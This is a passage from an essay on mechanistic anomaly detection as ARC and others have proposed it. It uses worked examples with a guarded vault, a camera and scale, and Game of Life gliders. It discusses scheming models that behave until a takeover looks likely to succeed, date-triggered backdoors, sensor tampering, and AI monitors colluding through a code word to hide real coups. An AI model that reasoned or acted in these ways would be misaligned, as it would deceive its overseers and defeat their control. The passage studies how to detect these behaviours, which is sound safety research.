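2. They choose a small number ε, larger than the share of the regularity that bad mechanisms could account for.
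3. They call a sub-explanation "plausibly good" if it still accounts for at least 1 − ε of the regularity.
4. Given a new input that shows the regularity, they find the plausibly good sub-explanation that accounts for the least of it. The amount it accounts for is the input's score, and a low score means a possible anomaly.

The rule is deliberately cautious. If the overseers chose ε correctly, the good mechanisms together account for at least 1 − ε of the regularity, so the sub-explanation containing exactly those mechanisms is among the plausibly good ones. Nobody knows which one it is, but if the least favourable of them accounts for the new output, the right one does too.

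In Christiano's simplest case, each mechanism has its own probability and no two operate together. Suppose the diamond appears on camera in half of all trusted forecasts, in one of five ways: nobody enters the room (probability 0.30), guards walk past (0.15), a cleaner dusts the pedestal (0.0497), a clever defence stops a robber (0.0002), or someone tampers with the camera (0.0001). With ε = 0.001, a sub-explanation can leave out mechanisms with a total probability of up to 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005, and with ε = 0.2 it can leave out up to 0.1.

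| Why the diamond appears | Probability | Verdict with ε = 0.001 | Verdict with ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | 0.30 | passes | passes |
| Guards walk past | 0.15 | passes | passes |
| A cleaner dusts the pedestal | 0.0497 | passes | flagged |
| A clever defence stops a robber | 0.0002 | flagged | flagged |
| Someone tampers with the camera | 0.0001 | flagged | flagged |

With ε at 0.001, a sub-explanation can lose up to 0.0005 and remain plausibly good. Dropping tampering loses only 0.0001, and a sub-explanation without it accounts for none of the effect when tampering is responsible, so such an input scores 0. Inputs where the clever defence is responsible also score 0, because dropping the defence loses only 0.0002. Dropping the cleaner would lose 0.0497, far above the limit, so every plausibly good sub-explanation includes the cleaner, and nights when the cleaner is responsible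 score 1. Overseers who are less sure of their trusted set might set ε to 0.2 to be safe. The limit is then 0.1, so a sub-explanation can drop the cleaner, the defence and the tampering together (a loss of 0.0500), and the detector starts to flag the cleaner's routine nights too.

A correct answer is possible with these numbers. If ε is at least 0.0002 but below 0.0004, a sub-explanation can leave out tampering but not the defence. At 0.0003, for instance, it may leave out 0.00015, which lies between the two probabilities. But this works only because the defence is twice as common as tampering on trusted inputs and the overseers have set ε within a very narrow range. If the two probabilities were swapped, any ε large enough to flag tampering would flag the defence too.

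When mechanisms never overlap, the rule tests how rare a mechanism is, flagging any whose share of the regularity is ε or less. This improves on measuring how rare activations are, since a brighter light bulb that makes no difference to the forecast wouldn't count. But the rule can still flag an honest response to a new situation, because such a response is rare almost by definition.

The same limit applies to the vault's three routes to a safe-looking diamond. If no night in the trusted set includes a robbery, a clever defence accounts for almost none of the regularity, so the rule flags it along with tampering. The overseers could add robberies to the trusted set, but only of kinds they had already thought of and could check. Christiano thought the problem could not be fixed with a single sensor, and he hoped to fix it by requiring two sensors to agree for the usual reason.

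### How finely to divide the mechanisms

The rule can also flag ordinary inputs. In an example from the Alignment Research Center post, ε is one in a billion, and the diamond's steady appearance has a billion equally important causes, which Christiano describes as types of object permanence. On a new input, the diamond looks safe because of type 79,927,168. That type accounts for only a billionth of the regularity, so a sub-explanation can leave it out and still be plausibly good, and the input scores 0. The detector therefore can't distinguish this harmless type from sensor tampering. Since the types are equally important, every other input would also score 0.

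Christiano considers this problem mild and manageable, and offers two remedies. One is to make ε smaller. If ε were half a billionth, no sub-explanation could leave out even one type, so every type would pass. But ε must stay larger than the share of the regularity that comes from tampering, so the overseers would need extraordinary confidence in their trusted set.

His other remedy is to ask the AI for a range of plans in which the reasons for the diamond's safety occur about as often as they normally do. The overseers would apparently judge these plans together. A sub-explanation that leaves out one type of permanence would still account for nearly all the plans, while one that leaves out tampering would fail to account for many of them if the AI had come to rely on tampering. This could catch a planner that repeatedly uses one rare mechanism, but it would also count against a planner that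 repeatedly uses a new, legitimate defence.

The number of mechanisms depends partly on how we describe them. In the five-way example, suppose someone divides "nobody enters" into a thousand equally common versions according to the temperature of the room. Each version has a probability of 0.0003, so with ε at 0.001 a sub-explanation can leave out any one of them, and the detector flags every quiet night. Or suppose someone combines "nobody enters" and "someone tampers with the camera" into one mechanism called "the picture doesn't change". Its probability is 0.3001, so every plausibly good sub-explanation must include it, and the detector doesn't flag tampering. The predictor and its forecasts are identical in both cases. Densities of activations depend on the choice of coordinates in much the same way.

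The most extreme way to divide the mechanisms is case by case. The Alignment Research Center post warns that choosing a sub-explanation must be like picking terms from a sum. It must not be like training a classifier that is free to label individual cases good or bad. If that freedom existed, one could take the full explanation and add "except on input x*". This exception costs nothing on the trusted set, because x* isn't in it, so the result is plausibly good. It accounts for nothing on x*, so x* scores 0, and the same trick works on every input. (The post describes the danger as being able to find a plausibly good reason that explains any instance. Since the score is a minimum, what does the damage is a sub-explanation that fails to explain the instance.)

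Heuristic arguments offer some protection against this. ARC's usual example is cumulant propagation, which calculates averages, variances, covariances and higher-order cumulants for one layer of a network and uses them to estimate the same quantities for the next. The final estimate combines terms that each represent a way parts of the network vary together. If an overseer drops a term, the estimate changes for every input that depends on it, so the overseer can't make an exception for just one. However, the calculation doesn't guarantee that the terms of a real network's explanation would match what people call reasons.

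### ARC's position in 2026

In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was putting about a third of its research into using explanations to detect anomalies, according to its post. It was working on a restricted version of the problem, recognising hidden triggers that an attacker had trained into a network, in cases where tracking covariances accurately predicts how much the network's output varies on the trusted set.

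By 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had changed its priorities. Winer's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which ARC had published by late May, lists five ingredients of ARC's plan for aligning a powerful AI and marks mechanistic anomaly detection as the only optional one. The main line of work is to analyse what a model has learned to estimate how often it would cause a catastrophe, without waiting for one to turn up in tests, and then to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low.

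Besides the missing conjecture, Winer, writing for himself and not for ARC, saw no serious evidence for anomaly detection. He could not begin to say how the technique would work and did not get the impression that anyone else at ARC could, although many of his colleagues were still optimistic. He also believed that a working version would solve both scheming and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in ways its designers did not intend.

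Matolcsi had reached a similar view a year earlier. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* he raised several theoretical objections to ARC's plans, but he was more worried that nobody really knew what any of the planned algorithms would look like. A current ARC researcher who replied to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* listed false positives in anomaly detection among the most serious objections, and left open whether ARC would overcome them.

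Winer's remark about conjectures concerns the problem as a whole, and people have tried to state parts of it. *MAD Agenda*, an individual researcher's plan, aims to propose concrete mathematical conjectures that would count as progress whether true or false. ARC has made the underlying notion of explanation more precise. Its *Competing with sampling* is about estimating a network's average output from its parameters and a mechanistic explanation, π. For simple networks with random weights, Winer reports an algorithm that estimates this average without π, and does so more efficiently than running the network on random inputs. Trained networks are much harder because training gives them structure that π has to describe.

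Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in the summer of 2026, and his announcement, *Returning to ARC*, did not reverse these priorities. He still believes that explaining the regularities in a model's observations will help define training goals in terms of what causes those regularities, which is the idea behind the diamond example. But he writes in a note that ARC hasn't spent much time on this recently, because he expects the main difficulty to be finding explanations at all. He thinks good explanations very likely exist, but he puts the chance that finding them is practical below 50%. In the discussion below the announcement, he said that ARC could not yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks.

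In the same discussion, Christiano described an approach that would avoid relying on the notion of a reason for as long as possible. The overseers would use their estimator to get the probability that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated an incident. That probability should rise sharply when a model starts trying to take over, unless the model could do so without any investigation revealing it. To cover that case, he wrote, ARC would eventually have to do the "philosophical work" of referring to the causes of patterns in our observations and not just to the observations.

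## How broadly a reason should be defined

In his interview with Filan, Xu doubted that anyone could look at a piece of software and count, say, seven distinct mechanisms behind its behaviour. He expected a layered mess, in which one process splits into two and these interact with a third. Anyone who claims that today's output had the same reason as yesterday's has to decide how finely to divide these processes. A fine division treats harmless events as having new reasons, while a coarse one can treat a betrayal as having the same reason as normal behaviour.

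### Three true explanations of one model

Filan described a model that stores a plan to behave well on day 1, day 2 and so on, then take over the world on day 50. Each day it checks the date and does what the plan lists for that day. Xu added that training might run only to day 40, while the overseers keep using the model until day 60. The model's good behavior on every trusted day can be explained in at least three ways.

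| Why the model played nice on days 1 to 40 | Day 45 | Day 50 |
|---|---|---|
| The date was one of the forty for which it has already played nice | flagged | flagged |
| It checked whether the date was before day 50, and it was | passes | flagged |
| It did what its plan listed for that day | passes | passes |

All three are true of the trusted days, but the narrowest produces a false alarm on day 45 and the broadest misses the takeover. The middle one classifies both days correctly.

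Filan and Xu disagreed about this model partly because they described it differently. Filan pictured it reading from a plan and wasn't sure that day 50 would be an anomaly. Xu pictured it running a check that had always come back true, which made day 50 an obvious break with the past. The weights determine which description is right. If the network compares the date with 50, the explanation in the middle row is available. If it stores a separate instruction for each day, it makes no such comparison, and the instructions for days 41 to 49 are as unused as the one for day 50. A detector then has to flag all ten or none.

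So there can be a right level of detail, but here we picked it out by knowing what happens on day 50.

### Harmless events that look new

Xu gave an example of the problem with a narrow definition. The date in training is always before 2023, so when the overseers use the model in 2024, a fact that held throughout training no longer holds, even though nothing is wrong. *MAD Agenda* includes a harmful counterpart, a model with a hidden rule to kill all humans if the year is 2027. A detector that reacts to unfamiliar years would flag both cases.

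Even the date may be unsafe to exempt, since it can affect a great deal of what a model does. In his reply to Xu, Filan recalled Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft released in its Bing search engine. Sydney ended up fighting with users who insisted that the year was 2023, because nobody had said anything like that to it in training.

In one of David Matolcsi's vault examples, a robber builds a swarm of nanobots to steal the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots down the nanobots carrying the diamond, which falls back into place before it leaves the vault. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any boundary could count sensor tampering as anomalous while counting this battle, with its novel physics, as the usual reason the diamond stays in place.

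Matolcsi's former colleagues at ARC agreed that something like the nanobot battle would probably cause a false alarm. But he suspected that the alarm would go off whenever a robber brought a somewhat different drill, while others expected it to take something more outlandish. He wasn't sure this was a real disagreement, because nobody had an algorithm whose behaviour they could disagree about.

Some tests proposed for these detectors favour narrow definitions. In one that *MAD Agenda* takes from Christiano, a language model writes stories in which a character screams. On the trusted set, the character always screams because the model represents the character as scared, but in a new story, the character screams because the model represents the character as excited. A good detector is supposed to notice the difference, which would be impressive. In ordinary use, though, flagging the new story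 would be a false alarm, because a story in which someone screams with joy is harmless.

Xu hopes that a narrow definition is practical, at least when new inputs come from the same source as the trusted ones. The overseers would list every mechanism that operates in, say, a million trusted samples and have the detector flag everything else. They would then inspect what it flagged and add the harmless mechanisms to the list. Xu puts the false alarm rate at around one in a million, because the overseers would already have seen anything much more common.

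That is about right for any single mechanism, but false alarms from many rare mechanisms add up. Suppose the harmless behaviour divides into k equally common mechanisms, and the overseers have n trusted samples. The chance that the next sample uses a mechanism missing from their list is (1 − 1/k)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−n/k). With a million samples and a thousand mechanisms, this is practically zero. Dividing the same behaviour into a million mechanisms raises it to about 37%, and dividing it into a hundred million raises it to 99%. The model and its inputs are the same in all three cases. More samples would help, as Xu says, but the number required grows with the number of mechanisms.

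### Betrayal for the usual reason

A broad definition avoids these alarms by describing the model's reasoning in general terms. But a scheming model's reasoning, described in general terms, never changes. Matolcsi argues that such a model betrays its overseers for the same reason that it used to behave nicely. It always takes whatever action is most useful at that moment for gaining power in the long term.

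We can put made-up numbers on this. Suppose a scheming model values another day of good behaviour at 10, a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at −100. If it thinks a takeover would succeed with probability p, an attempt is worth

100p − 100(1 − p) = 200p − 100.

The model prefers the attempt when its expected value exceeds 10, which happens when p is above 0.55. On the trusted set p never rises above 0.05, so an attempt is worth −90 at best and the model behaves. When p later reaches 0.7, an attempt is worth 40 and the model attacks. "It chooses the option with the highest expected value" accounts for every output, including the attack.

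*Deep Deceptiveness*, an essay on why training an AI to be honest might not work, argues that deceptiveness isn't a simple property of thoughts, and that an AI normally deceives people because of a fact about the world rather than some special ingredient of deception inside it. This fits the example, where the model attacked after its circumstances and its estimate of p changed, without any change in its aims or its method of choosing.

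Matolcsi adds that a scheming model may already have done small subversive things that nobody noticed during training. In that case the trusted set isn't clean, and even the step from obedience to subversion is not new.

Filan raised the same difficulty with a harmless example. Someone who learns chess has to start thinking about tempo and position, but at a very high level their reasoning has the same structure as before. A definition that broad could treat chess as nothing new, but Filan worried that it would also cover a model that is always waiting until it can take over.

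Some broad explanations are still useful, as another of Filan's examples shows. If a ball slides from rest down a ramp without friction, conservation of energy gives its speed at the bottom as √(2gh), where h is the height of the drop and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a drop of 5 metres this is about 9.9 metres per second, whether the ramp is straight or has loops in it. The argument covers many different routes, but not a ball that somebody placed at the bottom and pushed at 9.9 metres per second, even though an observer there would measure the same speed.

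A definition of "the same reason" should work this way, accepting many new routes to a result but no faked results. Physicists can make this distinction because they know to track energy. Nobody has found an equivalent quantity for good behaviour in an AI, and "it served the model's goals" clearly doesn't work as one.

### The approaching meteor

Xu's two responses to a meteor, deflecting it or exploiting the distraction to rebel, bring the two kinds of failure together. The overseers don't know in advance which response their AI will choose, so they need a single definition that works for both. The argument that no such definition exists runs like this:

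1. The trusted set contains no meteors, and both responses depend on calculations that the AI never had to make there.
2. A definition narrow enough to treat the rebel's new calculations as a new reason will treat the deflector's new calculations as a new reason too.
3. A definition broad enough to treat the deflection as the old reason has to describe the AI's reasoning in general terms, such as "it did what best served its goals".
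4. The rebellion also fits those terms.
5. So any definition that passes the deflection passes the rebellion, and any definition that flags the rebellion flags the deflection.

Xu called the objection behind this argument "extremely valid" in an informal discussion with Filan, though neither claimed to have proved anything. The argument's weak point is its assumption that a definition is equally broad about everything. A definition could be broad about engineering, so that any way of moving a rock counts as the old reason, but narrow about the overseers, so that any change in whether the AI expects them to stop it counts as a new one. A detector using that definition would flag the rebellion but not the deflection.

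However, somebody would have to choose where to define reasons broadly and where to define them narrowly, and they couldn't learn this from the trusted set, since it contains no meteors and no rebellions. They would have to know already that calculations about being stopped are the dangerous kind. This may be acceptable, but much of the appeal of anomaly detection was that overseers could do without such knowledge. The dangerous calculations may also be hard to separate from harmless ones inside a real network. For example, an honest AI might need permission to launch a rocket at the meteor, and would then have good reason to think about whether its overseers were paying attention.

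To choose the breadth of a reason automatically, *MAD Agenda* proposes a penalty on complexity, so that the explanation of a model's good behaviour doesn't also cover other things the model might do. But it notes that if a model is planning something evil, an explanation that mentions only its usual good behaviour is simpler than one that also covers its rare lapses, even though it is a worse explanation. *MAD Agenda* leaves open how to balance the two. A complexity penalty also has trouble with a scheming model, because "it acts normally" and "it does what serves its goals" are about equally short and both fit the trusted set, but only the first would stop applying when the model betrays its overseers.

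Philosophers have met a similar problem in the theory of knowledge. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if a reliable type of process produced it. In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998), Earl Conee and Richard Feldman objected that the process behind any one belief belongs to many types. Someone who recognises a maple tree through a window has used eyesight, eyesight in good light, and a particular way of telling maples by their leaves, and each of these may be reliable to a different degree. Conee and Feldman wanted a principled rule for picking the relevant type that gave sensible verdicts without abandoning reliabilism. A definition of "the same reason" similarly has to choose a level of description by some rule and get cases like the meteor right, without relying on a prior judgement that deflection is good and rebellion is bad. The overseers have the advantage that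 they can inspect the network that produced the output. But their trusted set includes only good behaviour, while a philosopher can test a rule on clear examples of both justified and unjustified beliefs.

### Flagging a constant that has changed

Xu's answer to the day-50 model doesn't mention its motive. He imagines somebody inspecting the system and noticing that it would murder everyone if its date check ever failed. The only good explanation for why it has never murdered anyone is that the check has come back true every time, so this fact becomes a step in explaining the model's good behaviour. On day 50 the check comes back false and the explanation no longer applies, so the detector can raise the alarm without knowing what the model is about to do. Xu hopes to flag any case where something that was essentially constant in training takes a different value.

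Taken literally, this definition would flag every new input, because each one lacks some property that all the trusted inputs share, even if that property is only membership in the trusted set. A sensible restriction, suggested by Xu's example, is to count only the shared properties that the explanation relied on. Days 41 to 49 would then not be flagged, because the explanation relied on the day being before 50, not on its being 40 or earlier.

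With this restriction, the rule catches both the day-50 model and the rebellion during the meteor, even though the rebel's motive has not changed. In the worked example, the model behaved because attempting a takeover was worth less than 10 on every trusted day. This stops being true when p reaches 0.7.

But suppose an honest AI expects a meteor with probability q, and a deflection costs 10 and has a 90% chance of preventing a loss of 100. An attempt is worth 90q − 10, which is positive when q is above about 0.11. On the trusted set q is practically zero, so part of the explanation for the AI's ordinary behaviour is that a deflection was never worth attempting. When a meteor appears, q is 1 and a deflection is worth 80. A constant has changed just as it did for the rebel, so the rule flags the deflection too.

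The rule flags the nanobot defence for the same reason, and Xu conceded that it has trouble with the year 2024. Whether it flags the new drill is less clear. It will if the explanation of past defences relied on every robber using the same kind of drill. The rule can also miss a betrayal. If Matolcsi's model sometimes found small acts of subversion worthwhile in training, the comparison that should reveal the betrayal may never have been constant.

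Xu's plan to have people review false alarms could work for the year 2024, but the reviewers would still have to decide how much their approval covered. If they approved only 2024, the alarm would go off again in 2025, but if they approved new dates in general, they would also have approved day 50 and the year 2027 in *MAD Agenda*. Xu thought this kind of review suited a world that isn't changing too fast, where people can take their time and the AI doesn't need to do novel things they don't understand. Neither condition holds in the case of a meteor.

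### Explaining why the act seemed useful

Erik Jenner accepts that a scheming model's good behaviour and its attempt at takeover share a reason, since the model is pursuing its own goals in both cases. He concludes that a detector can't accept just any reason as an explanation, and should also require an account of why the model thought this particular output would help it achieve its goals. He hopes a sufficiently good account would have to mention whether the model believes it can take over now, which it never believed in training.

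Xu made a similar point when Filan proposed "the AI wanted this to happen, so it happened" as a mechanism. Xu found the idea appealing but thought that mechanisms had to be more detailed. An AI's wanting something doesn't by itself make it happen, so an explanation should cover how the particular action causes the result.

In the worked example, Jenner's requirement means that the explanation has to include the model's estimate of p and the fact that it stayed below 0.55, not just that "it chose the option with the highest expected value". The requirement goes well with Xu's rule, because the explanation must then include the quantity whose change the rule would detect. However, a detector has to check whether p crosses that threshold as well as how unusual p is. If p had ranged up to 0.54 in training and then rose to 0.56, the model would attack even though the change was tiny.

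The requirement works especially well in another of Jenner's scenarios. Some AIs monitor other AIs, and their overseers train them on staged coups to make sure they report bad behaviour. However, the AIs share a code word that only an AI would know, and they use it to signal that a coup is real. A monitor that sees the code word reports that everything is fine. Its report normally depends on whether it has spotted bad behaviour, but here the code word is a crucial part of the reason. Both reports serve the monitor's goals, but their explanations differ once they have to include why each report seemed useful.

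Jenner's requirement also handles the year 2024 better than Xu's rule does, since the year seldom affects why an ordinary answer seemed useful. It should handle the AI journalist correctly too, because a coup changes what the journalist writes but not its reason for describing what its cameras show.

The deflection still fails. The honest AI thought it useful to deflect the meteor because it believed that a meteor was coming and that its plan would work, and it held neither belief on the trusted set. The nanobot defence fails in the same way, and so does the defence against a new drill if the AI chose its tactics to suit the drill. An overseer could try to limit the requirement to beliefs about taking over, but would then have to find and identify those beliefs in the network. Jenner's version of anomaly detection was meant to avoid the need to understand the parts of a network in this way.

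In this scenario, the AI was already scheming when the overseers collected their trusted set, and the anomaly appears only when the AI tries to do something bad. He calls this scary, but thinks the detector could serve as the only defence if the overseers were highly confident in it.

### Explaining the measurements

In the interview with Filan, Xu also suggests explaining the measurements instead of the AI's motives. Overseers would ask only whether the action puts the diamond on camera for the usual reason, not whether the AI chose it by an anomalous process. After a successful deflection, the sensors show healthy people for the usual reason, which is that the people are healthy. They could show healthy people after a rebellion only if the rebel had faked the readings.

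Of the three replies, this is the most promising for the cases the other two could not handle. The nanobots and the new drill no longer matter, since the diamond's actual presence in the vault still explains why it appears on camera. The year 2024 doesn't matter either, unless the date affects how the sensors work. The reply works only if the overseers restrict which behaviour they explain. If they also had to explain how the diamond stayed in the vault, the nanobots would matter again.

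The suggestion works less well for the day-50 model. Matolcsi points out that when the theft is the catastrophe, a model that knows it is no longer under constant oversight doesn't need to tamper with the cameras. There would then be no good-looking measurement to explain. If the overseers vet each plan beforehand by forecasting what the sensors will show, an honest forecast would reveal the theft, and they could reject the plan.

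But the forecast has to be honest. Xu's simplest version of the problem assumes a benign predictor, one that is really trying to forecast what will happen, which he says is unrealistic in a variety of cases. A scheming predictor, like the one in Christiano's paperclip example, would forecast accurately until a lie served it better. The overseers would have to explain the lie by what the predictor was trying to achieve, which would be the same goal it had when it forecast accurately.

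## Asking only that the sensors agree for the usual reason

### Plan, outcome or reading

To explain the measurements instead of the AI's motives, the overseers have to decide where the explanation should begin. When a plan works and the diamond appears on camera, the AI has chosen the plan, the plan has kept the diamond in the vault, and the camera has recorded it. An explanation could cover all of this or only the last step. (The overseers vet plans in advance, so each step takes place in a forecast, not in the vault itself.)

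In his interview with Filan, Xu described three networks. A policy network proposes an action, a predictor forecasts what the cameras will show afterwards, and an image classifier checks whether the forecast contains a diamond. Xu first wanted to explain the combined output of all three. Filan's example of a chess game against the devil is a problem for this approach, because an explanation that covers the policy network no longer applies once the AI has to think about chess, even if it plays honestly and wins.

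Xu suggested leaving out the policy network and explaining only the other two. Filan objected that somebody would then have to find the boundary between planning and evaluation inside a large trained network, or build the network with that boundary from the start. Xu thought a separate evaluator might work if it predicted consequences as well as the AI did. But he didn't know how to check whether it did, and he didn't find this version of the hope very plausible.

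Even with the policy network left out, the predictor has to work out that the AI will win the chess game before it can predict a diamond on camera, and it never had to do that on the trusted set. The explanation therefore has to start with the diamond already safe and cover only why it appears on camera. Xu reached this conclusion in the same conversation. He wants the diamond to be there, whatever the reason, and to appear on camera for the normal reason, meaning by a mechanism that was active on the trusted set.

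The same distinction applies to a patient's health. In the comments on the Alignment Research Center post, Vaniver pointed out that a new drug can't cure a cancer "for the normal reason" if nobody has ever cured that cancer. Christiano agreed, but answered that only the patient's appearance on camera has to have its normal cause. The patient must look healthy because the patient is healthy, as on the trusted set, but the drug can produce that health in a new way.

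Vaniver had half expected this answer and doubted that it would work for designs for a Dyson sphere, a structure built around a star to collect its energy. That doubt seems right, because overseers have many trusted examples of sensors showing healthy people as healthy, but none of sensors showing a working Dyson sphere. They therefore have no normal reason for the sensors' agreement to compare with. The proposal is better suited to protecting things people already have than to judging things they have never seen.

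Christiano and colleagues made much the same distinction in 2021. They wanted to distinguish a case where people are safe for reasons their overseers don't understand from one where everyone is dead but happy people appear on camera for reasons nobody understands.

### Why one sensor is not enough

With a single camera, the overseers cannot specify which point in the chain of causes they mean by "the diamond". If they require a sub-explanation to account for the camera's reading on the new input, it must include whatever produced that reading, whether a clever defence or a photograph taped over the lens, so both plans pass. If they drop the requirement, they return to the original rule, which flags both plans.

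A second sensor makes it possible to tell a defence from tampering. A defence affects both the camera and the scale through the diamond, while a tamperer usually has to interfere with each sensor separately.

Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2026), in *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies*, analyse a similar problem in ordinary data. An odd pressure reading in a factory may mean that the gauge is broken or that the pressure has really changed. A real change also alters whatever depends on the pressure, but a broken gauge alters only its own reading. If nothing in the data depends on the pressure, and broken gauges and real changes produce the same range of odd values, no amount of data will separate the two. (Confusingly, they call the real change the "mechanistic anomaly", which is nearly the reverse of ARC's usage.)

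Their method treats failures as independent and prefers explanations with few of them. This makes sense for gauges that break by accident, but a thief who has fooled the camera will try to fool the scale too. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) describes such an attacker in a system that counts pedestrians. The attacker picks false counts that fit an invented flow of people, so the sensors agree, and a detector that tests only for statistical irregularity misses the attack. Agreement between sensors is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the overseers have to ask what produced it.

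### A camera and a scale

In Xu's example, a camera checks whether something looks like a diamond and a scale checks whether it weighs as much as one. The diamond is present in half of the trusted cases, so each sensor reports a diamond 50% of the time. If the sensors were independent, both would report one 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5), but both do so 50% of the time because the diamond's presence determines both readings.

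The Alignment Research Center post turns this into a rule by adding one condition to the rule for sub-explanations:

1. The overseers explain why both sensors so often report a diamond on the trusted set.
2. Given a new input on which both report a diamond, they consider every sub-explanation that accounts for at least 1 − ε of that agreement on the trusted set.
3. They keep only those that also account for the camera's reading and the scale's reading on the new input, each taken separately.
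4. Among these, they find the one that accounts for the least of the agreement on the new input. If it accounts for little or none, they treat the input as possible tampering.

The added step, step 3, supplies the "any reason" part of Xu's formula. The explanation may include a wall nobody has built before, because the readings would be unexplained without it.

The rule is to look for an account on which the camera reports a diamond and the scale reports a diamond, but they do not both report one. This sounds absurd, and Filan wondered whether he had misheard. It would be impossible in a proof, because "both" follows from "each". But a heuristic argument includes only the links that someone has put into it, and Xu hopes to use arguments that don't have to include the link from "each" to "both".

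The missing link has to be defined carefully, because an estimator that assigns probability 1 to each reading and treats the readings as independent will multiply 1 by 1 and still calculate that both sensors report a diamond. Covariance avoids this problem. It is the average of the product of the two sensors' deviations from their means, so each night contributes its own product. When both sensors report a diamond, each is 0.5 above its mean, and the night contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. When neither does, the night contributes (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25. The average is therefore 0.25, which is the gap between 50% and 25%. The overseers can then ask which link in the explanation accounts for tonight's 0.25.

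### Five levers

Xu illustrates the method with a robber and an AI that can pull five levers for $1 each. The trusted set contains no robbers. Levers 1, 2 and 3 together build a wall that stops the robber. Lever 4 makes the camera show a diamond, and lever 5 does the same to the scale. An AI that looks for the cheapest way to get two good readings will pull levers 4 and 5 for $2 and let the robber take the diamond, because the wall costs $3.

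To put numbers on this, assume that each sensor has an independent 0.001 chance of falsely reporting a diamond when there is none. (Xu says only that such faults are rare.) On the trusted set,

P(camera reports a diamond) = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.5005,

P(both report one) = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.001² = 0.5000005.

Simultaneous faults therefore account for about one millionth of the cases in which both sensors report a diamond, and the diamond accounts for the rest. Xu wants the explanation to cover 99.9% of what happens in training, so ε is 0.001. With that threshold, a sub-explanation can assume that the two sensors never go wrong together, but it can't leave out the diamond.

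| Link in the explanation | Can a sub-explanation leave it out? |
|---|---|
| Wall → diamond stays | Not if the wall is what kept the diamond there, since neither reading would have an explanation |
| Diamond → both readings together | No, because it accounts for nearly all the agreement on the trusted set |
| Lever 4 → camera's reading | Not if nothing else explains the camera's reading |
| Lever 5 → scale's reading | Not if nothing else explains the scale's reading |
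| Levers 4 and 5 → both readings together | Yes, because it accounts for at most a millionth of the agreement on the trusted set |

If the AI pulls levers 4 and 5, a sub-explanation can include each lever's separate effect but omit their joint effect. It then explains each reading but not the agreement between them, so the detector flags the plan. If the AI builds the wall, every permitted sub-explanation has to include the wall to explain the readings and, because of the trusted set, the link from the diamond to both sensors. Together, these explain the agreement, so the plan passes, and it takes the least effort of any plan that does.

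Christiano's post gives the same list in terms of variance and covariance. A sub-explanation must keep the part about how variation in the diamond's safety makes the two sensors vary together, but it can leave out the part about how tampering does so. Of his three routes to a safe-looking diamond, the two without tampering both affect the sensors through the diamond being safe, while tampering affects them without that step.

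Xu also remarked that it wouldn't matter much if the AI built the wall and pulled levers 4 and 5 as well. The diamond would be safe, but the rule as Christiano states it would flag this plan. Lever 4 is enough to explain the camera's reading and lever 5 is enough to explain the scale's, so a sub-explanation can leave out the wall and, with it, the agreement. The false alarm does little harm here, because the same plan without levers 4 and 5 costs $2 less and passes.

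A more worrying false alarm could come from how the predictor computes the readings. The wall passes because it affects both sensors through a single variable for the diamond. Suppose instead that one part of the predictor tracks the diamond to draw the picture, and another part tracks it separately to compute the weight. The wall would then affect the two readings by separate routes, as the levers do, and a sub-explanation might keep each route but leave out their joint effect. Neither Xu nor Christiano draws this conclusion, but their examples assume that the network contains a single variable for the diamond, or something equivalent, that both readings depend on.

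### Gliders

ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* tries the method in a much simpler world than a vault. The game of life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that changes in steps by fixed rules. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears after four steps, one cell to the right and one cell down. Two sensors, A and B, sit 25 cells apart on a diagonal, so a glider that passes A reaches B 100 steps later.

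Some imaginary scientists can see only the sensors and don't know what a glider is. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps. B fires exactly 100 steps after A on 0.01% of steps, a hundred times the 0.0001% expected if the sensors were independent. The scientists suspect that something travels from A to B. They train a model that reproduces the pattern and want to use an explanation of the model's behaviour to recognise this unknown thing in new cases.

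Explaining the correlation works better than explaining the raw number of matches, because the correlation is the excess over independence and coincidences contribute nothing to it. Coincidences make up 1% of the matches (0.0001 out of 0.01), so a rule based on matches would need an ε above 1% before a sub-explanation could leave them out. Other rare causes do contribute to the correlation. In ARC's example, gliders account for 99.99% of it, and a pattern called an acorn, which spreads out and happens to set off both sensors, accounts for the remaining 0.01%. If the scientists require an explanation of only 99.9% of the correlation, a sub-explanation can leave out acorns.

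The equivalent of the clever defence is a glider gun, a structure that emits gliders. On the trusted set, every glider arose by chance from the random starting grid. A full explanation of the matches includes that fact, so the original one-sensor rule would flag gliders from a gun. ARC hopes that the two-sensor rule will not, because it picks out the latest common cause of the two readings and leaves out whatever happened before it. A sub-explanation must include the fact that a glider passed A and met no obstacle, because that is why B fired. It must also include the fact that such gliders set off A and then B, because it has to cover the trusted set. Together these facts imply that the sensors match, wherever the glider came from.

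ARC lists the verdicts it would expect if the method worked as sketched:

| What happened | Does it count as a glider? |
|---|---|
| One glider passes A and a different one passes B | No |
| A glider passes A and hits debris, but a new glider forms nearby and heads for B | No |
| A glider hits debris and begins to fall apart, but more debris happens to restore it | Probably not |
| A gun produces a glider, which travels from A to B | Hopefully yes |
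| Special machinery clears the debris out of a glider's path | Hopefully yes |

The machinery in the last row plays the same role for the glider as the wall does for the diamond. Whether this case counts as normal also depends on what the scientists chose to explain. If they explain the exact delay of 100 steps, a glider's normal motion still accounts for it, and ARC thinks the escorted glider is more likely to count as normal.

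Even with the extra condition, exceptions could still be written into an explanation, for instance by leaving out the joint effect whenever one particular cell is alive. ARC suggests two possible fixes. An argument that never uses the assumption about that cell might count as applying whether the cell is alive or not. Or the overseers might fix a single argument that doesn't mention the cell and allow themselves only to remove pieces of it. Both ideas seem reasonable, but neither has been shown to work.

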